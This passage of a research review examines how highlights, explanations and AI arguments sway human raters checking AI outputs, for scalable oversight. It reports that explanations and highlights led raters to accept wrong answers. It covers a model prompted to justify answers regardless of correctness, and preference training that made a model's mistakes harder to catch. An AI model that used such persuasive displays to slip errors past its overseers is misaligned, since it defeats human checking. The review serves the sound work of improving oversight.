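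This is the opposite of the distortion that the belief-bias account predicts, since marks that pointed to a silly answer led people away from a sensible one. People seem instead to have used the marks as a cue, and they were right to, because their job was to predict the model's answer. A rater judging whether "recorded" was correct would be wrong to follow the marks in the same way, but the experiment didn't test whether raters would do so.

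### What the true-answer rate measures

González and colleagues treat choosing the true answer as a sign of belief bias. But few crowdworkers can have had any belief about when someone first wrote down the Latin for "Norman". Those who chose "9th century" had probably read it in the passage, so the rate of true answers measures reading skill and effort at least as much as prior belief. González and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed, and Chen, Feng and colleagues have since urged researchers to measure such intuitions. At least 36% of the answers about the odd model without highlights matched neither the model nor the truth, which suggests that many participants were simply answering badly.

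The highlights may also have given the answer away, because participants saw them on the questions they had to predict. If the marked words include the model's answer, a participant can pick it out without understanding the model or reading the passage. González and colleagues argued that marking only ten tokens controls this risk. The limit reduces it, but if a one-word answer is among ten marked words, a random pick would still find it 10% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick from a 100-word passage. Feedback then shows participants which kind of marked word to choose. People who predicted the odd model with integrated gradients highlights took half as long as those without highlights, perhaps because they scanned the marked words and skipped the text.

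Alternatively, the highlights may have taught people the rule. The researchers could have tested this by removing the highlights after the practice questions and checking whether participants still predicted the model well.

González and colleagues stress most that the ranking of the two highlighting methods changed with the model. Integrated gradients did better with the good model (84% against 79%), and simple gradients did better with the odd one (69% against 58%). They report that the 11-point gap is statistically significant but do not say whether the 5-point gap is. They conclude that researchers who test highlights only on good models may pick the wrong method.

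The reversal also depends on leaving out the first 15 questions, which the researchers did after noticing that accuracy rose around that point. Over all 35 questions, simple gradients scored higher with both models, 82% to 71% for the good one and 64% to 34% for the odd one.

Comparing the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate of how people answered during practice, assuming every question counts equally. People with integrated gradients matched the odd model on only about 2% of the first 15 questions and chose the true answer on about 52%, much like people without highlights (57%). Those with simple gradients already matched the model on 57%. So integrated gradients barely affected people's answers until feedback showed them how to use the highlights. Raters who never get such feedback might keep ignoring them.

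All these comparisons rest on small groups, with about ten people in each of the 12 conditions, counting the versions with altered passages. The statistical tests compared averages for each question, so they did not account for the possibility that a few unusual participants skewed one group's results.

The altered passages contained distractor sentences, which resemble the question without answering it. In the parliament example, a distractor might say that New Zealand's parliament sat in Wellington in 1920. Such sentences fool models more than people, so the model's answer can differ from a careful reader's. With simple-gradient highlights, participants chose the true answer on 60% of these questions for the good model, and matched the model on 49%. González and colleagues take this as evidence that people relied on their prior beliefs. But people without highlights chose the true answer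 only 48% of the time, and prior beliefs can't explain the increase, since both groups had them. The highlights more likely helped people find the right words.

### Choosing the better model

In the second experiment, 48 participants saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better in general. Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced this protocol in 2016. González and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared a sensible model only with an obviously strange one, which people can reject because it clashes with their expectations. They therefore paired the good model first with a strange one and then with a more plausible one, a smaller version of BERT that scored about 20 points lower on a 100-point scale.

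Participants picked the good model over the odd one 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% of the time with simple gradients, a difference that was not significant. Against the plausible rival, accuracy fell to 52% with integrated gradients, about chance, but was still 85% with simple gradients.

The researchers attribute this to people no longer being able to rely on belief once both models roughly matched their expectations. That can't fully explain the result, because the participants who saw simple gradients compared the same two models on the same 120 questions and did well. The highlights must have made much of the difference. Participants also commented on how the worse model would fail. With the plausible rival, they called the marked words irrelevant in about half of the comments on integrated gradients, compared with about 15% of those on simple gradients.

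The comments show that participants relied on their beliefs, though mostly beliefs about what counts as good evidence. One participant rejected a model because the answer had to be a year and the model had highlighted no years. Others wrote that a model "does not highlight the right answer", so they had apparently decided on an answer first and then checked whether the model had highlighted it. This is a reasonable way to choose between models if the reader's answer is right.

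### Earlier experiments with highlights

González and colleagues were partly responding to Dong Nguyen's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018). Crowdworkers in that study saw film reviews with the ten or twenty most influential words highlighted, and guessed whether a classifier had labelled each review positive or negative. A comparison group saw random words highlighted. González and colleagues suggest that Nguyen's participants probably relied entirely on their own beliefs, since they had no training phase to learn how the classifier behaved.

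Nguyen's results don't support this. When the classifier wrongly called a negative review positive, 58% of guesses matched its label if ten random words were highlighted, and 85% did if the highlights were the ten words whose removal changed its output most. For positive reviews wrongly called negative, the figures were 36% and 78%. The highlights moved people towards the classifier's errors, as they later did in the experiment with the odd model. Even random highlights seem to have affected people. Participants who saw them guessed "negative" for only 48% of the negative reviews the classifier labelled correctly, and anyone going by the review alone should have done much better.

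Highlights influenced people less when they could not see why a word mattered. In a second task, the classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. It called one atheist post Christian because of words such as "thanks", "mail" and "seminary", which happened to be more common in the Christian group. Participants guessed "atheist", as the text itself suggested. Highlights may therefore act as a cue only when the reader's beliefs about evidence give them some support.

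Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to rule out two easy ways of predicting a model's output. They balanced the items so that the model was right on half of them, so a participant who always guessed the true label would score 50%. They also withheld explanations for the items participants had to predict, since these could give away the answer. In one test, their 32 students predicted the model's output before and after studying 16 examples with explanations. In another, called counterfactual simulation, the students predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of a text, and saw an explanation only for the original. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation for language models whose feature attributions have been put into words.

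Across both tests, LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around each input, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on records of people's income. On film reviews the gain was 1 point, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so LIME may have helped or harmed readers of text by a fair amount without the study detecting it.

González and colleagues object that people cannot learn how a model behaves from so few examples, and will fall back on their beliefs when the highlights are removed. Hase and Bansal's students did report trouble remembering what they had learned. A test without highlights therefore partly measures memory, though including them on the test items can reveal the answer.

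### Tasks on which people have little to go on

González and colleagues recommend using fictitious domains, in which nobody has prior beliefs, as well as poor models and distractor sentences. Researchers in other fields had already asked people to imagine recommending recipes and medicines to aliens. González's doctoral thesis, *Towards Human-centered Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes a related experiment in which 30 participants predicted classifiers' decisions on two familiar tasks and on three that the researchers kept secret. LIME marked the three most informative words in grey, so that the colour would not reveal the classifier's decision. The table shows how often participants' predictions matched the classifier's decisions.

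| Task | Told what the task was? | No highlights | LIME highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Yes | 55.7% | 69.4% |
| Hate speech | Yes | 56.2% | 71.5% |
| Sentence length | No | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Singular or plural subject | No | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| Present or past tense | No | 54.2% | 58.1% |

Highlights significantly improved people's performance on both familiar tasks and significantly worsened it on sentence length, where no choice of individual words could have revealed what the classifier was measuring. On the other two secret tasks, people were close to chance with or without highlights. The thesis's speculative explanation is that LIME works only when readers can supplement it with roughly correct beliefs. This seems plausible, since a grey mark on "was" means little to someone who isn't thinking about tense. Raters with no relevant beliefs might get very little from a highlight.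 But raters also see the model's answer, so they don't need the highlight to reveal it.

In the hate-speech task, as highlights brought people closer to the classifier's answers, their agreement with the true label fell from 71% to 61%. The classifier was right only 57% of the time.

Later researchers used similar controls. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) chose fake hotel reviews because people can barely tell them from real ones, with an accuracy of about 60%. They inferred that participants would have no preconceived notions. That doesn't quite follow, because people could hold strong beliefs about fake reviews that are of little use in spotting them.

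Their 173 participants guessed a model's verdict on each review and then edited the review to make the model less confident. During training, they saw highlights after each guess and could see how the model responded to their edits. The highlights did not improve the guesses. For a BERT model, accuracy was 57.1% without highlights, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. But participants did pay attention to the highlights when editing. With LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth, compared with about 20% expected from random editing. Highlights can evidently influence how people edit a text without teaching them how the model works.

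The best evidence that highlights can overcome a belief comes from an experiment with images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to predict the answers of image classifiers. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass in the background, so anyone who judged by the animal would predict its answers badly. Participants saw highlights only while learning, so the highlights could not reveal the answers during the test. By the third session, people who had learned without highlights predicted 63% of this classifier's answers correctly, compared with 84% for those who had learned with Grad-CAM, the most helpful method.

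In another of their tasks, the classifier had mislabelled half of the photographs, and there was no single rule to discover. People scored 59% without highlights and between 54% and 63% with them, depending on the method. Highlights seem to correct a false expectation when they repeatedly show the same telling detail, which is less likely when a rater's model makes a different mistake each time.

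*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of the same experiments, concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. In the third session, people who had trained with uninformative highlights scored 49% on the mislabelled photographs, ten points below those who had seen no highlights. But on a third task, sorting leaves, the group with uninformative highlights scored slightly higher than the group without highlights (80% against 79%), so uninformative highlights don't always do harm.

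Other researchers have used invented material so that participants have no prior knowledge of it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) uses synthetic images, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used artificial line graphs in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Baer and colleagues told 200 participants that an AI had sorted the graphs into two classes. A graph's class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the location of that stretch but not its shape, so participants could see the heatmap during the test without it revealing the class.

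The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Participants with nothing else to go on correctly predicted 69%, 63%, 54% and 53% of the AI's decisions, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The drop from full overlap to 85% was not significant, but the drops to 70% and 55% were.

Participants did not always notice that they had failed to work out what the AI was using. Among the 98 people with the two least accurate heatmaps, 70 named a wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, and only 22 said they saw none or described just the heatmap. Misplaced highlights can't explain all of these errors, because 31 of the 51 people with perfectly accurate heatmaps also named a wrong pattern. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how many people would have named a wrong pattern anyway.

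## Experiments on judging whether an output is correct with highlights present

Raters who grade correctness already know the model's answer, but highlights can make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Experimenters have tested this with highlights from feature attribution, highlights that a language model adds to its own answer, and marks from an error detector. None of the experiments with text recorded what each participant believed before seeing the display.

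### Highlights from feature attribution

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked crowdworkers whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or mostly negative. Each person judged 50 reviews, either all of beers or all of books. The display showed a classifier's suggested answer and confidence for each review. In one condition, it also highlighted the words that had most influenced the suggestion, according to LIME. About 100 people took part in each condition.

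The classifier was right on 84% of the reviews, roughly as often as people working alone. The researchers wanted this balance because earlier studies had used models that were much more accurate than people. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with a model's predictions and highlights, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. When a model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more will improve their accuracy, even if it also stops them from thinking.

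Highlights made no significant difference to overall accuracy with the evenly matched classifier. People judged 88% of beer reviews correctly with highlights and 89% with only the classifier's suggestion and confidence. But highlights made people more accurate on beer reviews when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Short written arguments had the same two effects on questions from an American law school admission test.

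On book reviews, by contrast, highlights improved people's accuracy on the classifier's errors by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these errors for themselves and learned to distrust the classifier. But the caption of their chart describes the book reviews as having fewer questions that people found easy, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Belief bias could instead explain the improvement, if highlights strengthened the doubts of people who already disagreed with the classifier. Participants also found out after every review whether they had been right, which raters seldom do. The classifier made only eight errors in each set of 50 reviews, so a few unusual reviews could have produced the whole difference between beer and book reviews.

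Another condition also highlighted words that counted against the suggestion, in a second colour. Someone reading a review that begins with praise and ends with a complaint might stop at the highlighted praise, but would be less likely to miss the complaint if it were highlighted too. In a pilot study, the second colour seemed to reduce the harm on reviews that the classifier got wrong. In the main study, highlights in two colours did no better overall than highlights in one.

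*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people. One was Grad-CAM, which lays a heatmap over the picture. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. These findings concern trust and accuracy, not what participants had expected to see in the pictures.

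Newer verification experiments seem to use displays other than highlights. Baer and colleagues used an attribution-style heatmap in 2026, but their participants predicted an AI's decisions instead of checking them. Baer and colleagues describe the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed, because explanations have made people rely on wrong decisions more in some studies and less in others.

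### Highlights that the model adds to its own answer

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had language models repeat each question with tags around its key facts, then write a solution with matching tags wherever it used those facts. Software turned the tags into coloured highlights. The highlighted words may differ from those an attribution method would pick out.

The researchers collected 120 tagged solutions, half of them wrong, to arithmetic problems and reading questions. They deleted the tags to make a plain version of each solution with the same words. Sixty-three students then judged ten solutions each, either all highlighted or all plain, with a limit of two minutes per solution and no scratch paper.

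| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Spread between students (standard deviation) | 28.3 points | 20.3 points |
| Wrong solutions judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Spread between students (standard deviation) | 22.0 points | 30.1 points |
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| d′, from the averages | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c, from the averages | −0.11 | −0.45 |

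Students who saw highlights accepted 45% of the wrong solutions, compared with 28% for students who didn't. They were more willing to accept solutions in general, and they also seem to have been somewhat worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

Students' results varied widely, so some of these differences are uncertain. If about half of the students were in each group, the fall in accuracy on wrong solutions is about 2.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is probably real. The rise on correct solutions is only 0.9 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The loss of sensitivity depends on both figures, so it is uncertain too.

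Each student judged only about five wrong solutions, so chance alone would make their scores vary by a little over 20 points. The plain group's scores varied by hardly more than that, but the highlighted group's varied by 30, which suggests that highlights misled some students much more than others. Differences in students' prior beliefs might explain this, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure them.

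The researchers counted a time-out as a judgement that the solution was wrong, which may also have affected the results. Students reading plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would make them look more sceptical than they were. Suppose a tenth of their judgements were time-outs, spread evenly over correct and wrong solutions, and the highlighted group had none. Excluding the time-outs, the plain group would have accepted 88% of correct solutions and 31% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.65 and a c of −0.33. On those figures, highlights made students only slightly more willing to accept solutions but reduced their sensitivity considerably.

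Some of the wrong solutions that students accepted show how highlights might mislead. In one passage, a player kicked three field goals in the last quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two of them and answered "two", so a reader who checked only the highlighted words would have found no mistake. In another case, the model highlighted the right facts about a bank of fog crossing a city, but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. This error was still visible, but the highlights may have reassured readers that the model had understood the problem.

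The field-goal case fits older research on reading that Nguyen and colleagues cite. In 2019, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues found that good highlights saved people time and effort in classification tasks, while bad ones made them less accurate. Attribution highlights may tend to be bad in the cases that matter most to a rater. For example, if a model outputs "Canberra" because it failed to use "1927", an attribution method will probably leave "1927" unmarked.

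Nguyen and colleagues argue that their highlights would still help in practice, because models are right more often than not. They estimate a user's accuracy as

P = M × A₁ + (1 − M) × A₂

where M is the share of solutions that are correct, A₁ is the user's accuracy on correct solutions and A₂ is the user's accuracy on wrong ones. With the students' results, highlights raise P whenever M is above about 75%. But this measure rewards people for accepting everything. If 90% of solutions are correct, students score 78% with plain text and 82% with highlights, while someone who accepts every solution without reading it scores 90%. Raters have to find the other 10%. At that rate, 3.8% of the solutions that students accept would be wrong with plain text, and 5.6% with highlights.

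### Marks from an error detector

Error marks might make raters stricter. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, studied this with 21 professional translators who graded English-to-German translations. A program that prompts GPT-4 to list errors had already marked suspicious words. The translators could delete, move or add marks, and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results with those of translators who had to find all the errors themselves.

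Translators who saw the program's marks gave an average score of 76.7, compared with 81.8 without them. They left an average of 1.63 marks per segment (about 18 words), compared with 0.45 for unaided translators and 1.51 for the program alone. The researchers did not ask translators how good they expected the translations to be.

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. One of their reasons is that translators edited the marks as often at the end of the task as at the beginning. This suggests that the translators did not come to rely on the program more over time, but they could have relied on it too much from the start.

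In their main test, the researchers planted errors by replacing part of a translation with nonsense, such as "squirrels are never", and made sure the program left it unmarked. A translator who looked only at the marked words would miss it. Translators with the program's help marked 71% of these errors, while those without help marked 56%, so the program's marks evidently did not stop them from reading the rest.

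However, translators with help were less likely to lower their scores for damaged translations. Each translator scored both the original and the damaged version of a translation. Those with help gave the damaged version a lower score in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without. The average penalty for the damage was also smaller with help, at 23.2 points compared with 26.9. Researchers use the scores to rank translation systems, so lowering the score matters more than marking the error.

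It's unclear why the two measures disagree. Each damaged translation contained only one planted error, but translators with help left 2.3 more marks on the damaged translations than on the originals. Without help, the difference was 1.0. Some of the extra marks may have come from the program, and these could have prompted translators to look more closely at the damaged versions. If so, the 71% overstates how well translators find errors that the program misses.

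The experiment also tested only one kind of over-reliance. A translator can miss an error because the program did not mark it, or accept a mark on words that are fine. Zouhar and colleagues planted errors to test for the first mistake, but did not plant false marks to test for the second. This gap is significant because they chose a program that tends to mark too much. When it made a single mark in a segment, translators removed the mark in only 28% of cases. They may have been right to keep the others, since unaided translators could have missed many real errors, but the experiment can't show how many marks were correct.

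One result does suggest that the program influenced the grades. Both the program and the translators it helped ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 as the best, and the researchers acknowledge that their method favours systems built on the same language model as the program.

There is some evidence that the marks also improved the grading. Scores from translators with help agreed slightly better with a separate expert evaluation (a correlation of 0.29, against 0.24 without help), so the fall in average scores may partly reflect real errors that unaided translators missed. Translators with help also agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.53, against 0.38), though seeing the same marks may also have led them to make the same mistakes.

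### Prose explanations and retrieved passages

Several recent experiments have compared richer kinds of help than highlights. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check an AI's answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place. Each person checked up to 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong. One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most wording with the answer and its label. The last group read an explanation from a language model, which the researchers had told to justify the answer whether or not it was right. (For some of the wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong instead.)

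Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the reported averages imply that the groups accepted answers at quite different rates.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
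| Written explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

Explanations hardly changed sensitivity (d′) but made people much more willing to accept answers, while retrieved paragraphs made them more cautious. The sensitivity estimate for the explanation group is imprecise because d′ changes quickly when acceptance is close to 100%. The groups differed most on answers that were lists or summaries. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to accept an answer when checking it takes a lot of effort.

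In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with a language model's answers. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (it is about 48%). Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
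|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

In the first row, d′ is negative because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues first asked 50 other people to answer the questions without help, and kept only those that fewer than half of them got right. On these questions, most of the 50 found the wrong answer more believable.

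Explanations made people agree more with both correct and wrong answers. Links made them agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

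Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*, used a task closer to real oversight. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, recruited crowdworkers to check the accuracy of single sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, reached a verdict and stated its confidence. Different groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of this material. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences for which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time, less often than those of raters working alone.

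Raters did best when they saw the search results and quotations without the verdict. On sentences the assistant judged correctly, this raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the assistant was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for raters without help, so the quotations did no measurable harm. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but where it was wrong, it made raters significantly less accurate than those without help, despite repeated warnings that the material could be misleading. A verdict by itself did no statistically significant harm, but a verdict with a confidence score did.

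Attribution highlights are somewhere between quotations and arguments. Like a quotation, a highlight points raters to text they can read and judge. But the words that most influenced an answer may together look like an argument for it.

In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. Experiments with beginners, such as the one with 63 students, may therefore be a poor guide to how experienced raters respond to highlights.

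A much smaller experiment found no clear effect of explanations. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, a difference well within chance. The researchers also propose a useful measure. They divide answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the working, then average raters' accuracy with the working across the groups. A rater who accepts everything scores 50% on this measure, however accurate the model is.

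Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters and found that training a model on preferences made its mistakes harder to catch. They looked at wrong arithmetic answers that raters had misjudged without seeing the working. Seeing the working led raters to judge 72% of these answers correctly before the model's preference training, but only 60% afterwards. If the same is true of human raters, training on their preferences could make their later grading less reliable.

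People also follow wrong answers when they see no supporting material. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Experimenters therefore need a comparison group that sees the same answers without highlights, or they will blame the highlights for errors that people would have made anyway.

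### Which account the results fit

Most of these results fit the cue account, in which a display makes people more or less favourable to an output regardless of what they already believe. The students in the highlighting experiment are unlikely to have had an opinion on how long an invented fog bank takes to cross a city, yet those shown highlights accepted more wrong solutions. Irons and colleagues chose articles on unfamiliar topics, and explanations still had a large effect. The direction of the effects also matches what the marks mean. Highlights on a model's evidence made people more accepting, while error marks lowered scores, though the lower scores may partly reflect real errors.

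The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because the pilot study shows which answers people found believable. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, and the increase in log-odds was larger for correct answers (0.56) than for wrong ones (0.29). If explanations mostly strengthened existing beliefs, they would have raised agreement with the wrong answers, which most people believed, and lowered it for the correct ones. The results are therefore evidence against the belief-bias account, at least for prose explanations. They are weaker evidence about highlights, because a prose explanation can give people new facts, and the explanations of correct answers contained better ones.

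Belief bias could still explain the rise in acceptance through raters' beliefs about the model. Someone with no opinion about the fog may still think that a language model has an 80% chance of solving the problem, which is 1.39 in log-odds. If highlights made this person weight that belief by 1.3, they would add 0.42 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds that the solution is right by about 1.5. A cue of the right strength would have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues can't use the rise in acceptance to tell the two accounts apart without knowing how reliable each student thought the model was.

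Averages can also hide an effect of belief, because opposite changes among believers and doubters cancel out. Bansal and colleagues published the data from their experiment, including the judgements of people who worked alone. Someone could use the data on book reviews to check whether highlights pushed people towards the answer that most unaided people gave to each review. This would test the effect of the group's belief, not each person's own, because the people who saw the highlights didn't give their opinions beforehand.

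## Studies of what raters believe before they grade

Several studies of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, recorded what people believed beforehand, which the experiments with highlights on text did not. Participants said which answer they favoured and how sure they were, then saw arguments from a language model instead of highlights. These studies can therefore test whether raters' priors are weak.

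### A belief about the model in place of one about the answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, and told everyone that the model was right most of the time.

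Before the conversation, participants were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when they said they weren't just guessing, they were right only 60% of the time. On average, they assigned a probability of 0.53 to the answer that the model would later favour. Some may have held firm beliefs that cancelled out in this average, but the group clearly knew little about the answers.

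After the conversation, participants gave the model's answer an average probability of 0.81. The model got one of each participant's questions wrong. Participants ended up with the correct answer in 72 of these 192 cases, so they sided with the model's error 62.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they sided with the model about 82% of the time when it was right. These rates give a d′ of 0.60 and a c of −0.62, so participants leaned strongly towards accepting the model's answer and were poor at spotting its errors. They may have been even worse at spotting errors than these figures indicate, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

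What participants believed about the model could account for most of this shift. Suppose a rater thinks the model is right on a share r of such questions. With two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of the model's answer = rater's own log-odds + ln(r / (1 − r))

The participants started at a probability of 0.53, which is 0.12 in log-odds. If they took "most of the time" to mean 80%, the second term is 1.39 and the total is 1.51, a probability of 0.82. They ended up almost exactly there, so the instruction could have produced the whole average shift even if they learned nothing from the conversation.

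The participants probably learned something, since they moved by 1.51 towards the model's answer when it was right and by only 0.80 when it was wrong. A general belief about the model would have moved them equally in both cases. Because everyone received the same instruction, the study can't show how much of the shift came from that instruction.

As with the fog problem, highlights that strengthened a belief about the model could sway raters who know nothing about the subject. With the invented k of 0.3 from the belief-bias account, the highlights would add 0.04 to these participants' log-odds if only their own opinion of the answer counted. If their belief about the model counted too, the highlights would add 0.43, raising the probability from 0.81 to 0.87.

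Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people who consulted a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants in the original experiment might have succeeded partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. A rater who does this relies on a belief about the model when they have no belief about the answer.

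Material on the screen can weaken this deference. Half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. They moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. Starting from a probability of 0.53, these shifts would lead to 0.77 and 0.85. The group that read both arguments was also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although its overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

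In a second study, 106 paid freelancers had much more time to answer 48 questions each on the same kinds of subject. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of web research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants became more confident in its answer after their research, even when it was wrong, despite a bonus of $15 per correct answer.

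Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, suggesting that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Alternatively, the evidence on the web may have been misleading for these questions, which could also be why the model got them wrong. Ten people who did the same research without seeing the model's answers were 73% accurate, about the same as everyone else. Their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only their overall accuracy.

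Expectations about a model may affect ordinary evaluations as well. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

### Strong views and unfamiliar subjects

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, looked for people with strong beliefs. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. In one part of the study, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer over three rounds, and the judges could question it.

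Before hearing from the adviser, judges with mainstream views were right on 63% of claims and sceptics on 59%. Evidently, a strong view on a subject doesn't determine whether someone judges specific claims about it correctly. For example, someone who trusts masks could easily reject the true claim about cloth masks because it sounds like criticism of masks. The judges may still have relied on their general views, since those views could have helped on some claims and hurt on others, leaving only a small gap in accuracy.

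The judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Judges' initial ratings scored 0.27, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by reporting 50% every time. Their strong beliefs were poorly founded even if some judges used the scale to express a feeling of certainty instead of a probability.

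The judges often changed their answers despite their strong views. Figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges switched in about 60% of the sessions in which the adviser disagreed with them, and in about 14% of those in which it agreed, although they describe disagreement with the adviser as often provoking resistance.

The more confident judges were in a correct initial answer, the less often they abandoned it. The rate was 41% among those with low confidence, 36% with moderate confidence and 27% with high confidence. Confident judges were also less likely to give up a wrong answer (42%, against 54% of those with low confidence). This fits the finding from everyday arguments that a belief's influence grows gradually with its strength.

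In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, choosing scientific subjects that most people know little about. Their 507 participants first stated a general belief, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal.

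Participants chose the correct specific statement 48% of the time, with an average confidence of about 57 on a scale from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). So they knew almost nothing about the specific points, but they did not answer at random. In the three conditions without group decisions, people whose general belief was right chose the correct statement 65% of the time, compared with 29% of those whose general belief was wrong.

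Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to fit the wrong general belief, so the link is probably stronger than in ordinary rating work. The link still weakens the assumption that raters have no prior on an obscure question. For example, people who know where Australia's parliament sits now will probably have an answer in mind when asked where it sat in 1920, even if they have never thought about it.

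In one condition, 80 participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Their confidence rose from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The table compares the three studies. For Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, it covers only the single-adviser sessions.

| | Recchia and colleagues, first study | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
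|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 68 | 80 |
| Subject | Law, medicine, Lojban | COVID-19 | Unfamiliar science |
| How often the AI favoured the right answer | 75% | About half | About half |
| Correct before the AI's help | 55% | 61% | 51% |
| Switched answers | Not reported | 37% | 43% |
| Correct afterwards | 71% | 60% | 49% |

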